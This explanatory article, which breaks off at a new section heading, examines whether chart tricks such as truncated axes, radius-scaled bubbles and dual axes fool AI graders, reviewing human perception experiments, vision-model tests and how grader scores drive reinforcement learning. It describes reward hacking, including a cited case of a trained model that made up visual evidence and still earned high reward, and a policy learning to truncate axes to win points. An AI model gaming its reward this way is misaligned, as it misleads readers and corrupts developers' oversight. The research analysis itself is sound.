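# Can AI graders be fooled by the chart tricks that fool human readers?

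## How chart tricks work and what an AI grader does

A chart trick, which papers on the subject often call a *misleader*, is a design choice that leaves the data in a chart unchanged but leads readers to a wrong conclusion about them. The best-known trick is the truncated axis, a value axis that does not start at zero. Claire Lauer and Shaun O'Brien used one in a 2020 experiment on human readers, and *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) later tested AI models on the same chart. Its two bars show the 15,509 homes sold in 2015 and the 16,303 sold in 2016, on a vertical axis that starts at 15,000. Sales rose by 5.1%, but the 2016 bar is 2.56 times as tall as the 2015 bar.

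Readers of the chart rated how much home sales increased, from 1 ("a little") to 6 ("a lot"). An honest chart of the same data, with its axis starting at 0, came with the same question, so the two charts form a matched pair. No rating is correct in itself, since people can reasonably disagree about whether 5.1% is a lot. But because the data are identical, anyone who rates the increase higher on the truncated chart is responding to how it is drawn.

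AI models now grade work that contains charts like this one. They score reports, figures and other models' answers, and developers use the scores to train new models. Models that read charts are misled by many of the tricks that mislead people, though not always by the same ones or to the same degree. Tonglet and colleagues found that GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have since replaced, answered 55.9% of questions correctly on misleading charts and 89.5% on non-misleading ones. The two sets contain partly different questions, so the tricks may not explain the whole gap. There is less evidence that misreading a chart leads a grader to give an undeserved mark, and less still that models learn to draw distorted charts because they earn better marks.

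### The lie factor

The American statistician Edward Tufte held that the proportions in a drawing should match those in the data. Many visualisation researchers discourage truncated bar charts for that reason, according to *A Lie Reveals the Truth* (2019). The usual measure of how far a chart exaggerates is Tufte's lie factor, which is the relative change shown in the graphic divided by the relative change in the data. A value of 1 means the chart is faithful, a value above 1 means it exaggerates the change, and a value between 0 and 1 means it understates it.

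For two bars the lie factor has a simple form. Let v₁ and v₂ be the two values and b the number at which the axis starts. The heights of the bars are then proportional to v₁ − b and v₂ − b, so the relative change in height is

(v₂ − v₁) / (v₁ − b).

The relative change in the data is (v₂ − v₁) / v₁. Divide the change in height by the change in the data, and v₂ − v₁ cancels:

lie factor = v₁ / (v₁ − b).

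For the home sales this gives 15,509 / 509, or about 30.5. Dividing the bar's 156% growth by the 5.12% growth in sales gives the same answer.

It may look odd that v₂ has dropped out, but it makes sense. Once the designer has fixed the baseline and the first bar, the chart magnifies every rise by the same factor, whether sales went up by 1% or by 20%. What matters is how close the baseline comes to the first value:

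| Axis starts at | 2016 bar as a multiple of the 2015 bar | Lie factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.14 | 2.8 |
| 14,000 | 1.53 | 10.3 |
| 15,000 | 2.56 | 30.5 |
| 15,400 | 8.28 | 142 |

Cutting away nearly two thirds of the 2015 bar adds fairly little exaggeration. Most of the exaggeration comes when the baseline is close to the data.

The lie factor depends more on the comparison being made than on the chart. Reading the same two bars from right to left, as a fall from 16,303 to 15,509, gives a lie factor of 16,303 / 1,303, or about 12.5. The lie factor also measures only the distortion in the drawing, so it doesn't show whether a reader is misled. A person who checks the axis can recover the 5.1% from any row of the table. The case against truncation is strongest for bar charts, because the whole length of a bar represents its value. Line charts rely more on position and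 slope, and starting their axis at zero can make a real change too flat to notice.

### Bubbles and double scales

Area distortion exaggerates differences without changing an axis. In *The Perils of Chart Deception*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) produced it by making each bubble's radius, instead of its area, proportional to the value. Since the area of a circle is πr², doubling the value doubles the radius and quadruples the area. The area grows by 300% while the data grow by 100%, so the lie factor, the ratio of the two, is 3.

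More generally, if one value is k times another, the lie factor is (k² − 1) / (k − 1), or k + 1. Unlike with the truncated axis, the distortion depends on the size of the change. The lie factor is near 2 for small changes and reaches 11 for a tenfold increase. If bubble radius were proportional to home sales, a 5.1% increase in sales would increase the area by 10.5%, a much milder exaggeration than the truncated axis produces with the same numbers. Making the radius proportional to the square root of the value removes the distortion, so a doubled value gets a radius about 1.41 times as long.

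This assumes that the reader judges area. Somebody who compares the widths of the bubbles will get the right ratio from the distorted chart and too small a ratio from the honest one. The labels used in the literature are also confusing. In the appendix to their paper, Tonglet and colleagues list a misleader called "area encoding", in which values are scaled linearly to areas, and say it leads readers to underestimate the values. By Tufte's measure, such a chart has no distortion. Two papers that report results about "area" may therefore be describing opposite errors.

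A dual-axis chart, which plots two series against two different value scales, gives a designer even more freedom. For example, suppose one series rises from 100 to 110 and another rises from 10 to 20. If the left axis, for the larger series, runs from 90 to 120 and the right axis runs from 0 to 30, both lines start a third of the way up the chart and end two thirds of the way up. The lines coincide, although one series grew by 10% and the other doubled. Every point is at the correct height on its own scale. The right axis starts at zero and shows its series without distortion. The left axis starts at 90, which by the formula for bars gives a lie factor of 100 / (100 − 90) = 10, the same factor by which the two growth rates differ.

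The dual-axis trick works because the designer can choose the bottom and top of each axis, which is enough to put the start and end of a rising series at any two heights, as long as the end is above the start. The designer can then largely decide whether two such lines run together, cross or drift apart. Mahbub and colleagues note that the design often suggests a spurious correlation. Starting both axes at zero would show growth rates accurately, but comparisons of level could still mislead, because a series in the tens could appear above a series in the hundreds. One of the real charts that Tonglet and colleagues used shows abortions and cancer screenings on two different axes. The heights of the two lines cannot answer the accompanying question, which is whether there were more abortions than cancer screenings in 2011.

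### Two routes from a chart to an answer

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Software typically cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It turns the words of the question into numbers in much the same way, and the model processes the two together to produce its answer. Unless someone supplies the data separately, the model has no table of values and no separate record of where the axis starts. The "15,000" at the foot of the home-sales chart is part of the image, as are the bars.

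From there a model can reach an answer by two routes. It can read the ticks: find the printed numbers along the axis, line up the top of each bar with them, arrive at roughly 15,500 and 16,300, and do the arithmetic. Or it can judge the shapes, comparing one bar with the other directly. On an honest bar chart the two routes agree, so a good score on ordinary chart questions does not reveal which one a model took. On the truncated chart, reading the ticks gives an increase of about 5% and judging the shapes gives one of about 156%. (These are two kinds of information in the image. Nothing guarantees that a network keeps them apart internally, and a model may well blend them.)

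Some evidence suggests that models can read the axis ticks correctly and still answer from the shapes in the chart. Tonglet and colleagues had InternVL2.5-8B, a small open model, write out the data tables behind misleading charts, and checked the tables by hand. It got 81% of the 21 truncated-axis tables right. Truncation doesn't prevent this, because the model only had to align the tops of the bars with the axis to recover the values. Yet across the 19 models in the main experiment, accuracy on truncated-axis questions averaged 25.1%. Comparing one model's tables with the answers of 19 models is loose, but an inability to read numbers off an axis can't easily explain so low an average. In a separate check, three models often seemed to ignore axis labels that they had extracted correctly.

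A model can also make mistakes when reading the ticks. InternVL2.5-8B did not produce a correct table for any of the eight dual-axis charts. In one example, it read both lines against the left axis, then switched to the right axis for 2022. A truncated axis leaves the printed numbers usable. A bubble's size has no axis, so a reader who distrusts the shapes needs value labels or a size legend, which the designer may not have provided. A dual-axis chart has plenty of printed numbers, but the reader must also match each line to its scale.

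The wording of the question probably matters too. It's hard to answer "How many homes sold in 2016?" without reading the axis ticks. But "How much did sales increase, from a little to a lot?" can be answered from an overall impression of the chart. So can "How clear and convincing is this figure?", which is closer to what people ask a grader.

### What a grader receives, and where its score goes

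An AI grader, which papers also call a judge, is a model that scores or ranks a piece of work. It receives the work, usually with the task that prompted it and a list of criteria called a rubric. The grading prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has slots for the task, the response and the rubric, and asks for one rating from 1 to 10. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training research assistants, uses a prompt with a single criterion and a scale from 0 to 2. Neither template has a slot for a picture. If a grader used a template like these to score a model's writing about a chart, it would receive the text but not the chart.

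Some graders get more information. In *Chart-RL* (2026), a language model compares an answer to a chart question with a human-verified reference answer, accepting "5200" for "5,200", and also judges whether the reasoning is valid. *ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests graders on chart-to-code work, in which a model writes a program that redraws or edits a chart. The paper describes such a task as having a reference chart, an optional instruction and an optional data source. The grader looks at the program's chart and, depending on the test, either picks the better of two charts or decides whether to accept a single one.

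Whether a grader can catch a chart trick depends partly on what it is given. Suppose the axis starts at 0 in the reference chart of home sales and at 15,000 in the new one. A grader that sees both charts can spot the mismatch without working out how home sales changed. A grader with the data can calculate the change. A grader with only the new chart and a rubric is in the same position as the people in Lauer and O'Brien's experiment.

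In reinforcement learning (RL), the score becomes a reward, and training makes outputs with higher reward more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. In *MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the policy looks at a chart and writes code to reproduce it, and a computer runs the code to draw a new chart. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then compares the new chart with the original on chart type, layout, text, data, style and clarity. Each criterion is worth up to 10 or 20 points, and the software rescales the total out of 100 to a number between 0 and 1. That number goes into a weighted sum with two mechanical rewards, one for matching details such as text and colours and one for the format of the output.

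The policy makes eight attempts at the same chart, and the training algorithm compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four attempts earn 0.70 and four earn 0.75, the average is 0.725 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so the advantages are −1 and +1. The advantages would be the same if the rewards were 0.700 and 0.705. Even a slight preference in the grader can therefore steer the policy, provided that it is consistent and other differences between the attempts do not outweigh it.

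Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the intended task better. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace it to the gap between what developers want and the proxy that training can score. A grader reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument, to use their example, can get the same score. Their formal definition requires the true objective to get worse, but the looser sense also covers a policy that gains reward while its work stays the same. Tang and colleagues show how easily a scoring rule leaves room for reward hacking. A chart with overlapping text earned the full mechanical reward of 1 because the rule compared the text's contents without checking for overlap. Hacking requires no intent to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scored well.

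### Two meanings of "fooled"

An AI grader can be fooled in two ways. It can misread the data, for example by taking the home-sales chart to show sales more than doubling, or it can give an undeserved score, such as full marks to a report that deserves half. Misreading the data often does not lead the grader to give an undeserved score.

The rubric may not cover the size of the increase. If it covers only legible labels and consistent colours, a grader can misread the chart as showing that sales doubled and still mark it correctly. Similarly, a grader given a reference may reject a copy with a truncated axis because of the axis alone, without determining how many homes were sold.

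A misreading can even lower a report's score. If a report puts the accurate sentence "Sales rose by about 5%" under the truncated chart, a grader that goes by the shapes may see a contradiction and mark the report down. That score is an ambiguous training signal because the policy could recover the points either by starting the axis at zero or by keeping the axis and writing that sales soared. The misreading would raise the score only if something made a large effect worth more than a small one, such as a rubric that rewards striking findings or a grader that favors clear contrasts.

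A grader can also give an undeserved score without misreading the data. Wu and colleagues found that many graders tend to accept flawed charts, and that some favour a chart because of where it appears in the presentation order. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a trained model that answered a chart question correctly but made up the visual evidence for its answer, and still received a high reward. They distinguish the training reward from what they call oracle correctness, which is whether the response actually does the task. Similarly, a grader might read the increase in the home-sales chart as 5.1%, notice the axis, and still award full marks because the rubric doesn't mention axes.

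For training, this last case is as bad as any misreading, because the policy receives only the score, not how the grader interpreted the home sales. A difference in score between an honest and a distorted chart of the same data could teach a policy to truncate its axes, and a test of how well models read charts does not measure that difference.

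## Experiments on human readers

Experiments on people have tested both ways of being fooled. In some, readers give a number or a fact, and researchers mark the answer right or wrong. In others, readers rate how large a difference seems, and researchers compare the ratings within a matched pair, as with the home-sales chart. A trick can have almost no effect on one measure and a large effect on the other, and the truncated axis is the clearest example.

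### How accurately people judge shapes

Much of this research goes back to a 1984 paper by the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill, who broke chart reading into elementary judgements, such as comparing two lengths or two angles, and measured how accurately people made them. *Evaluating Graphical Perception with Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes their two main experiments. One compared bar charts, where people judged positions, with pie charts, where they judged angles. The other compared grouped bars, which share a baseline, with divided bars, whose segments are stacked and so mostly start at different heights. Participants looked at two marked values and estimated what percentage the smaller was of the larger.

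Cleveland and McGill scored each answer with the formula

error = log₂(|judged percentage − true percentage| + 1/8).

The logarithm keeps a few wild guesses from dominating the average, and adding 1/8 gives perfect answers a score, since zero has no logarithm. A perfect answer scores −3, an answer 4 points off scores about 2, and an answer 8 points off scores about 3, so beyond the smallest errors, each extra unit of score means the error has roughly doubled. The formula measures how large errors are but ignores whether readers guess too high or too low, which matters because a chart trick works by making most readers err in the same direction.

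*Let's Get Vysical* (2023) gives the resulting ranking, from most to least accurate: position along a common scale, position on identical but unaligned scales, length, direction, angle, slope, area, volume, shading and colour saturation. In 2010 Jeffrey Heer and Michael Bostock repeated the experiments with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (Reda, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ranking largely held.

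The ranking implies that accurate perception can make a chart trick work better. A truncated axis leaves the top of each bar at the correct position on the scale, but the bars' lengths are no longer proportional to the values, and people judge lengths well. A reader who compares the two home-sales bars should see quite precisely that one is about two and a half times as tall as the other, and so overestimate the difference in sales. A dual-axis chart should be even more misleading, because it invites readers to judge which of two points is higher, the judgement people make best, when the heights belong to different scales.

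Bubbles are different because people consistently underestimate areas, as Reda and colleagues note. The psychologist S. S. Stevens described biases of this kind with a power law, in which perceived size is proportional to actual size raised to some exponent. With a commonly quoted exponent for area of 0.7, a bubble with twice the area of another looks only about 1.6 times as large. If a designer doubles the radius instead, the bubble has four times the area but looks about 2.6 times as large. When the value doubles, the correctly scaled bubble would therefore look too small and the distorted one too big, though by much less than its lie factor suggests.

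These are predictions about averages, and individuals vary a lot. *A case to study the relationship between visualization readability and literacy* (2024) reports that only 22% of the 118 participants in a study by Davis and colleagues followed the expected order of bars, pies, stacked bars and bubbles. The ranking can also depend on the task. *The Risks of Ranking* (2022) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which the ranking failed when people compared averages across several data points. The charts in Heer and Bostock's replication also kept their axes, tick marks and gridlines, which, according to *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (2026), can raise or lower accuracy independently of the shapes.

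Reda and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should stop testing one combination of chart type and task at a time, because the results rarely carry over to other combinations. Their main example is rainbow colour scales. Decades of studies found that people cannot reliably turn hues back into numbers, so guidelines advised against these scales. But when a later study asked people to find the odd one out among several maps, they did better with the rainbow scale than with the recommended one, because the rainbow's bands of colour made the shape of the data easier to see. In a second study, the better scale depended on whether the odd map differed in one small feature or in its overall pattern. Reda and colleagues conclude that perception depends on the finished image, which the data and small design choices also shape. They propose using computational models of human vision to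 predict what people will perceive.

They criticise studies that rank ways of encoding data. Most experiments on chart tricks only compare two drawings of the same data, which can reveal an effect without any general ranking. But the point about generalising applies fully to these experiments too. An experiment with one truncated bar chart measures the effect of that chart, and a different baseline, data set or question could change the result.

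### Ratings of truncated charts

Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, credit Anshul Pandey and colleagues (2015) with the first experiments on deceptive charts. A course note on that work, *How Deceptive Are Deceptive Visualizations?*, lists the four techniques they tested: a truncated axis, area used to show quantity, a changed aspect ratio (the width of a chart relative to its height) and an inverted axis. The inverted axis reverses the message, so a rise looks like a fall, while the others exaggerate or understate it. Changing the aspect ratio of a line chart had the largest effect. Truncating the axis made differences between bars seem larger. Pandey's team used only one pair of charts for each comparison, so the sizes of the effects may depend as much on the particular charts as on the tricks.

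Lauer and O'Brien's 2020 study, the source of the home-sales chart, had much the same design and limitation. It used four matched pairs of charts: a truncated bar chart, a truncated line chart, a bubble chart and a three-dimensional pie chart. Tonglet and colleagues cite it as evidence that people rate the same data differently depending on which version they see.

The most informative rating experiments showed each person many charts. For *Truncating the Y-Axis* (2019), Correll, Bertini and Franconeri recruited 40 people online and showed each of them 48 simple charts, half bar charts and half line charts. The vertical axis started at 0, 25 or 50 and ended at 100, and the first and last values differed by 12.5% or 25%. Participants said which value was larger or whether the values were rising, then rated from 1 to 5 how different the values were or how quickly they were changing.

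Readers got the direction right in 98% of answers, but their ratings rose with each step of truncation. Starting the axis at 25 instead of 0 raised ratings by 0.36 points on average. This increase was small, but so was the distortion. If the first bar stands at 75, an axis starting at 25 gives a lie factor of 1.5 and one starting at 50 gives a factor of 3, compared with 30.5 for the home-sales chart. The wording of the question made a difference of only 0.07 points.

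Correll and colleagues found no detectable difference in ratings between bar charts and line charts, although they had expected truncating the y-axis to affect bars more. A null result from 39 usable participants can't rule out a small difference, but people evidently respond to a steep line much as they do to a tall bar.

To test whether people were ignoring the numbers on the axis, Correll and colleagues ran another experiment in which 25 people had to type in the values of the first and last bars before rating how much the values differed. The numbers they typed were roughly correct, and greater truncation did not detectably increase their errors in estimating the change between the bars, but their ratings still rose with truncation.

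Of all the human findings, this one is the most relevant to graders. It means that even people can read the data correctly without basing their judgement on it, so a test that asks only for values would miss the effect. However, the charts had no subject matter, and participants first saw eight of them covering the full range of visual slopes, to get a feel for the scale. They had no way to know whether a 12.5% change was a lot, so they had little to go on except how big it looked. Someone rating a change in their own rent might rely more on the numbers. Correll and colleagues expect the subject to matter and left that question to later work.

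### Warnings and corrections

If people judge a chart by its look even when they know the numbers, warning them about the trick should have a limited effect. Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019) found this in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*. Across five studies, 83.5% of participants judged differences to be larger on truncated bar charts, and the effect persisted after participants learned how truncation works. Expertise gave little protection, since doctoral students in the humanities and in quantitative fields were both susceptible. The quantitative students were slightly more resistant, but only when neither group had been warned, perhaps because they already knew what the warning said.

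A designer can also put the warning into the chart. Correll and colleagues tested two ways on 32 people: a visible break in the axis and the bars, and bars that fade out at the bottom to suggest they continue below the chart. Neither reliably lowered the ratings. The overall comparison of designs was borderline (p = 0.05) and follow-up tests found no difference between any two designs, so a sample this small could have missed a modest benefit. Most participants were familiar with truncation, as 78% correctly answered a separate test question about a truncated axis in the same experiment.

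Replacing a misleading chart works better than warning readers about it. In a 2022 study in the *Journal of Science Communication*, Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues compared four ways of correcting bar charts with manipulated vertical axes. All four helped, and showing people an accurate chart of the same data helped most. Some of the benefit remained a week later. An accurate chart probably works better because it gives readers a different picture, while a warning leaves them looking at the same tall bar.

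### Questions with a right answer

Truncation looks much less harmful when the question has a definite answer. Long and Kay showed 122 people grouped bar charts of a company's monthly profits, with a 2020 bar and a 2021 bar for each month. Each person did one of four tasks: picking the month with the larger difference between the two years, picking the month with the larger percentage change, estimating a difference, or estimating a ratio.

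The design rests on a piece of algebra. Suppose profits in April rise from 60 to 78 and profits in May rise from 50 to 60. April has the larger difference (18 against 10) and the larger percentage change (30% against 20%). Truncating the axis stretches both differences equally, so April's difference looks larger wherever the axis starts. Percentage changes behave differently, because a reader who goes by bar height compares each rise with whatever remains of the first bar:

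| Axis starts at | Apparent rise in April | Apparent rise in May |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% |
| 30 | 60% | 50% |
| 37.5 | 80% | 80% |
| 40 | 90% | 100% |

Past 37.5 the chart shows May growing faster, which is false. May's first bar is shorter, so the same cut removes a larger share of it. For any two months A and B, with first values A₁ and B₁ and differences ΔA and ΔB, the crossover comes at the baseline t where

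ΔA / (A₁ − t) = ΔB / (B₁ − t).

Long and Kay call a truncation *monotonic* if it keeps the true order and *non-monotonic* if it reverses it. If one month has the larger difference and the other has the larger percentage change, no truncation can change which percentage looks larger.

When people compared differences, truncation had no detectable effect, whether or not it reversed the order of the percentages. When they compared percentage changes, truncation that preserved the order did not lower the chance of a correct answer, but truncation that reversed it lowered that chance by 12.5 percentage points (95% interval 5.5 to 19.5). The effects on numerical estimates were small. Order-reversing truncation increased the average error by about 0.6 units on a scale of 100 for differences and by about 1 percentage point for ratios, though the interval for ratios just included zero.

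Long and Kay's results are compatible with those of the rating experiments because the tasks were different. Long and Kay's participants had to give a number or pick a month, and they first did four practice questions with the correct answers shown afterwards. In Correll's third experiment, too, estimates of change stayed accurate while the ratings shifted. In both sets of results, people could mostly recover the data from a truncated axis when the question required it, but questions about size or importance don't require it.

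### Accuracy on CALVI and CHARTOM

Two tests written for people have since become standard for AI models, so human scores on them are the usual benchmark. One is CALVI, a test of critical chart reading. Its 497 online participants each answered 15 questions on misleading charts and 15 on well-made ones. Tonglet and colleagues report that average accuracy was 80% on the well-made charts and 39% on the misleading ones. Individual scores on the misleading charts ranged from 0 to 93%.

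Chart tricks don't account for the whole drop. Some CALVI charts mislead by leaving things out, such as by showing only a few selected years or hiding uncertainty. For many of these, the correct answer is that the chart doesn't contain enough information, which is an unusual answer on a test. The honest and misleading questions also aren't matched pairs, although many of the honest questions closely resemble misleading ones.

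CHARTOM uses matched pairs of honest and misleading charts. In *Various Misleading Visual Features in Misleading Graphs*, Rho, Rau and colleagues (2024) made 56 such pairs, four for each of 14 tricks. They collected answers from 78 undergraduates and kept those from the 68 who passed a set of simple check questions. The students first watched a video instructing them to work quickly, as if scrolling through social media. Averaged over the tricks, accuracy was 89% on the honest charts and 49% on the misleading ones.

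Bharti, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *CHARTOM*, turned the same charts into a benchmark for models and published their own figures for the same 68 students. For some tricks the two sets of figures differ widely:

| Trick | Correct, honest → misleading (Rho and colleagues) | Correct, honest → misleading (Bharti and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Line chart, uneven time intervals | 95% → 8% | 95% → 8% |
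| Line chart, dual axis | 81% → 16% | 81% → 16% |
| Line chart, inverted axis | 97% → 17% | 97% → 17% |
| Line chart, truncated axis | 88% → 59% | 49% → 32% |
| Bar chart, truncated axis | 87% → 61% | 69% → 47% |
| Bar chart, pictures as bars | 96% → 92% | 81% → 73% |
| Bar chart, axis extended far too high | 90% → 92% | 24% → 31% |

The figures agree wherever students chose from a list and diverge wherever they typed a number, so the scoring rule is probably the cause. One bar chart shows 250 dogs adopted in 2018 and 300 in 2019, on an axis that starts at 240. Students are told that the 2018 dogs eat a million bags of food in their lifetimes and are asked how much the 2019 dogs eat. The correct answer is 1.2 million bags, but a student who compares the heights of the bars will say 6 million. Bharti and colleagues accept answers within 10% of the correct one. Rho and colleagues set the cutoff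 at the geometric mean of the correct answer and the misled one, about 2.7 million here. Their rule would therefore count an answer of 2 million as correct, even if the bars had heavily swayed the student.

Under the stricter rule, average accuracy over the 14 tricks falls to about 75% on honest charts and 34% on misleading ones. The familiar figures of 89% and 49% are therefore partly due to lenient marking, and comparing them with model scores marked to a tighter tolerance overstates how well humans do relative to models. The drop from honest to misleading charts depends less on the marking rule. For truncated bars, it is 26 points under one rule and 22 under the other.

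Rho and colleagues class truncation as having a negligible effect, which seems to be a mistake. They rely on an odds ratio of 1.44 for truncated bars, but their own accuracy figures give odds of a correct answer of about 6.5 to 1 on the honest charts and 1.6 to 1 on the truncated ones. That is a ratio of about 4.2, a medium effect on their scale. The natural logarithm of 4.2 is 1.43, so the published figure may be the logarithm of the odds ratio. Their statistical model also adjusts for differences between students and questions, but this usually makes the ratio larger. In their data, truncation lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points for line charts and 26 for bar charts, which fits Correll's finding that the two are about equally vulnerable.

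Dual axes produced the most striking result among the tricks in the previous section. One question shows the number of tanks held by two fictional countries, Tomainia and Bacteria, and asks which had more in 2021. With two possible answers, guessing would be right half the time. Across the four dual-axis charts, students were right 16.1% of the time, compared with 80.8% on the honest versions. A score that far below chance on questions like this means that most students were misled rather than just confused. They compared the heights of two lines drawn on different scales, as we would expect from the ranking of visual judgements.

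That result covers only four charts and one kind of comparison. It doesn't show whether dual axes lead people to see a false correlation between two series, the danger Mahbub and colleagues describe. The comparison between tricks is also unreliable, because the questions differed as well as the charts. A dual axis can reverse the answer to "which country had more?", and the answer choices included the wrong answer that the trick suggests. The questions about truncated axes asked for a calculation, though truncation never changes which bar is taller. If the students had only had to say whether more dogs were adopted in 2019, truncation probably wouldn't have fooled any of them.

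In Rho and colleagues' paper, people score 91.5% on bar charts that use pictures or icons in place of plain bars, such as a chart of apple harvests in which students work out how many trucks each variety needs. They score 95.5% on the honest versions. Tonglet and colleagues incorrectly report the 91.5% as accuracy on "area encoding" and conclude that the trick hardly misleads human readers. Readers can compare the height of a stretched picture with the axis, but they can't do this with a bubble. The 91.5% is therefore weak evidence of how well people cope when a bubble's radius is proportional to its value, and it drops to 73% under Bharti and colleagues' scoring.

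### When truncation is the right choice

In many cases a chart that starts at zero is misleading, though all of this assumes it is the honest one. Tableau's *Truncating the Y-Axis*, a post that accompanies the paper by Correll and colleagues, gives the example of body temperature. 37°C is normal and 38°C is a fever, but on an axis starting at zero the second bar is less than 3% taller than the first. *National Review* published a chart of global average temperature on an axis that included 0°F, which flattened the warming trend into what looked like a straight line, even though such a chart exaggerates nothing by Tufte's measure.

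The measure works poorly for temperature because the "relative change in the data" depends on the scale. A rise from 37°C to 38°C is an increase of 2.7% in Celsius, 1.8% in Fahrenheit and 0.3% in kelvins. Home sales have a true zero, so a 5.1% increase stays the same in any unit.

Writers on charts disagree about when an axis must start at zero, and Correll and colleagues review the debate. Darrell Huff, whose *How to Lie with Statistics* made the truncated chart notorious, wanted every chart of positive values to start at zero. Alberto Cairo asks for a zero baseline when a chart uses height or length to show values, which covers bars and exempts lines. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West also exempt lines, because a line chart does not use an amount of ink to represent an amount. Even Tufte advises choosing a baseline for a time series that shows the data, rather than extending the axis to zero.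 These arguments are about how a chart encodes its values, but the experiments tested what readers take from it. They give little support for exempting lines, since people rated truncated lines much as they rated truncated bars.

Correll and colleagues raise a more basic objection to a simple reading of their own results. They argue that "how big is the difference?" has no correct answer because no general standard fixes how severe a given change should seem, so a higher rating on a truncated chart isn't an error. Every choice of axis, including starting at zero, makes a difference look larger or smaller, and designers can't avoid responsibility for that choice by following a rule. They reject dividing charts into honest and dishonest ones.

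The objection limits what a matched pair can show. A higher rating for the truncated home-sales chart shows that the design influenced readers, but not that the lower rating is right. With body temperature, readers of the truncated chart would give the more sensible rating. So the experiments by Lauer and O'Brien and by Correll and colleagues are good evidence that design sways judgement, but weaker evidence that people end up with false beliefs.

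But the objection applies only to questions of that kind. Questions about the number of bags of dog food or which country had more tanks have correct answers. Even judgments of an effect's size can sometimes be checked against a standard from outside the chart. Jessica Witt asked people to sort differences by statistical effect size, which compares a difference with the ordinary spread of the data. They made the fewest errors when the axis covered 1.5 standard deviations. By that standard, an axis that extends far beyond the data can also mislead, by making a real effect look trivial.

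Another response is to give readers both the truncated and the full view. *A Lie Reveals the Truth* presents an interactive chart that shows the full view except while the reader asks for the truncated one. This reduced exaggeration under some conditions, but it doesn't help with a printed figure or a screenshot.

Long and Kay offer the most usable rule, because it depends on the question the chart has to answer. If a designer knows that readers will compare differences, truncation is acceptable and can make the differences easier to see. If readers will compare percentage changes, the axis should start at zero, or at least low enough that it doesn't reverse the apparent order of those changes. If the designer doesn't know what readers will ask, a fixed truncated axis is probably a bad idea. Anyone grading a chart also needs to know what question it has to answer. For example, the home-sales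 axis suits a reader who wants to know whether 2016 sales beat 2015 sales by more than 500 homes, but it misleads a reader who wants to know how fast the market grew.

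## Perception tests on vision models

People judge heights well and areas badly, which affects how chart tricks work on them. Researchers have tested whether models share these strengths and weaknesses by giving them similar simple judgements to make. Most of the tests use pictures with no printed values, so the model has to answer from the shapes. Models match people on some judgements, beat them on others, and fail at a few that people find trivial.

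### Comparing bars, angles and areas

In *Evaluating Graphical Perception Capabilities of Vision Transformers* (2026), Poonam, Vázquez and Ropinski repeated Cleveland and McGill's tasks with vision transformers, networks that compute how the patches of an image relate to each other. Many vision-language models use one to process images. They trained three designs from scratch, the largest being Swin. For each task they generated 100,000 small black-and-white drawings with random noise, using 60% for training and the rest for validation and testing. The networks had to output the number behind each drawing, such as the length of a line. The human scores for comparison came from earlier experiments.

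| Judgement | Error, people | Error, Swin |
|---|---|---|
| Position, common scale | 3.30 | 2.81 |
| Position, unaligned scales | 3.14 | 2.61 |
| Length | 3.49 | 1.84 |
| Direction | 3.75 | 0.72 |
| Angle | 3.28 | 0.88 |
| Area | 3.63 | 2.25 |
| Volume | 5.18 | 2.67 |
| Curvature | 4.13 | 0.93 |
| Shading | 4.16 | 0.36 |

These scores use Cleveland and McGill's logarithmic scale, so an extra point means roughly double the error. Swin beat people on all nine judgements, but its ranking of them was very different. It did best on shading, which is near the bottom of the human ranking, and worst on position along a common scale, which is at the top. Poonam and colleagues give a second set of Swin scores, in which position along a common scale ranks seventh. From that set they conclude that Swin and people agree on the rank of three of the nine judgements: unaligned position, direction and shading.

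The results reversed when the task was to compare bars within a chart. Across Cleveland and McGill's five types of bar chart, human error rose from 1.40 on the easiest to 2.72 on the hardest, or from about 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Swin's error was between 4.71 and 4.76 on every type, or about 26 points. An error that large and constant suggests that the network never learned the task. If Swin's charts used the original bar heights, a program that always answered 40% would have been off by only about 18 points on average.

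Poonam and colleagues conclude that vision transformers are unreliable for low-level chart judgements, but the errors on these charts may have come from coarse patches that blurred the differences between bars. When they gave the plainest of the three designs smaller patches, its error fell from 5.05 to 2.14, close to the human average of 2.01. Smaller patches didn't help on the other tasks. Swin also did badly when the test drawings differed from the training drawings in details such as the width or position of a shape. The study therefore shows what small, specialised networks can learn, which may differ a lot from what a general-purpose grader perceives.

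The evidence on general-purpose models is weaker. *Evaluating Graphical Perception with Multimodal LLMs* reports that GPT-4o and three other models available in 2024 beat people at comparing bars. That claim is unreliable because the models gave answers between 0 and 1 and the paper appears to score their errors on that scale, while the human errors are in percentage points. One of the best results was an average error of 0.17. If that means 17 percentage points, it is several times the human error and about as good as always answering 40%.

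In *Graphical Perception* (2025), Kang, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini seven perception tasks using 315 charts. In the best conditions, the tasks that were hard for people were also hard for the model, with a correlation of 0.90. But design changes that didn't alter the data, such as whether the segments of a chart touched, lowered its accuracy by up to 41%. *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding* (2026) found that GPT-5.5's estimates of line length grew roughly in proportion to the true length, as people's do. Perceiving length this way doesn't protect a model from a truncated axis any more than it protects people.

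### Do models make the same mistakes as people?

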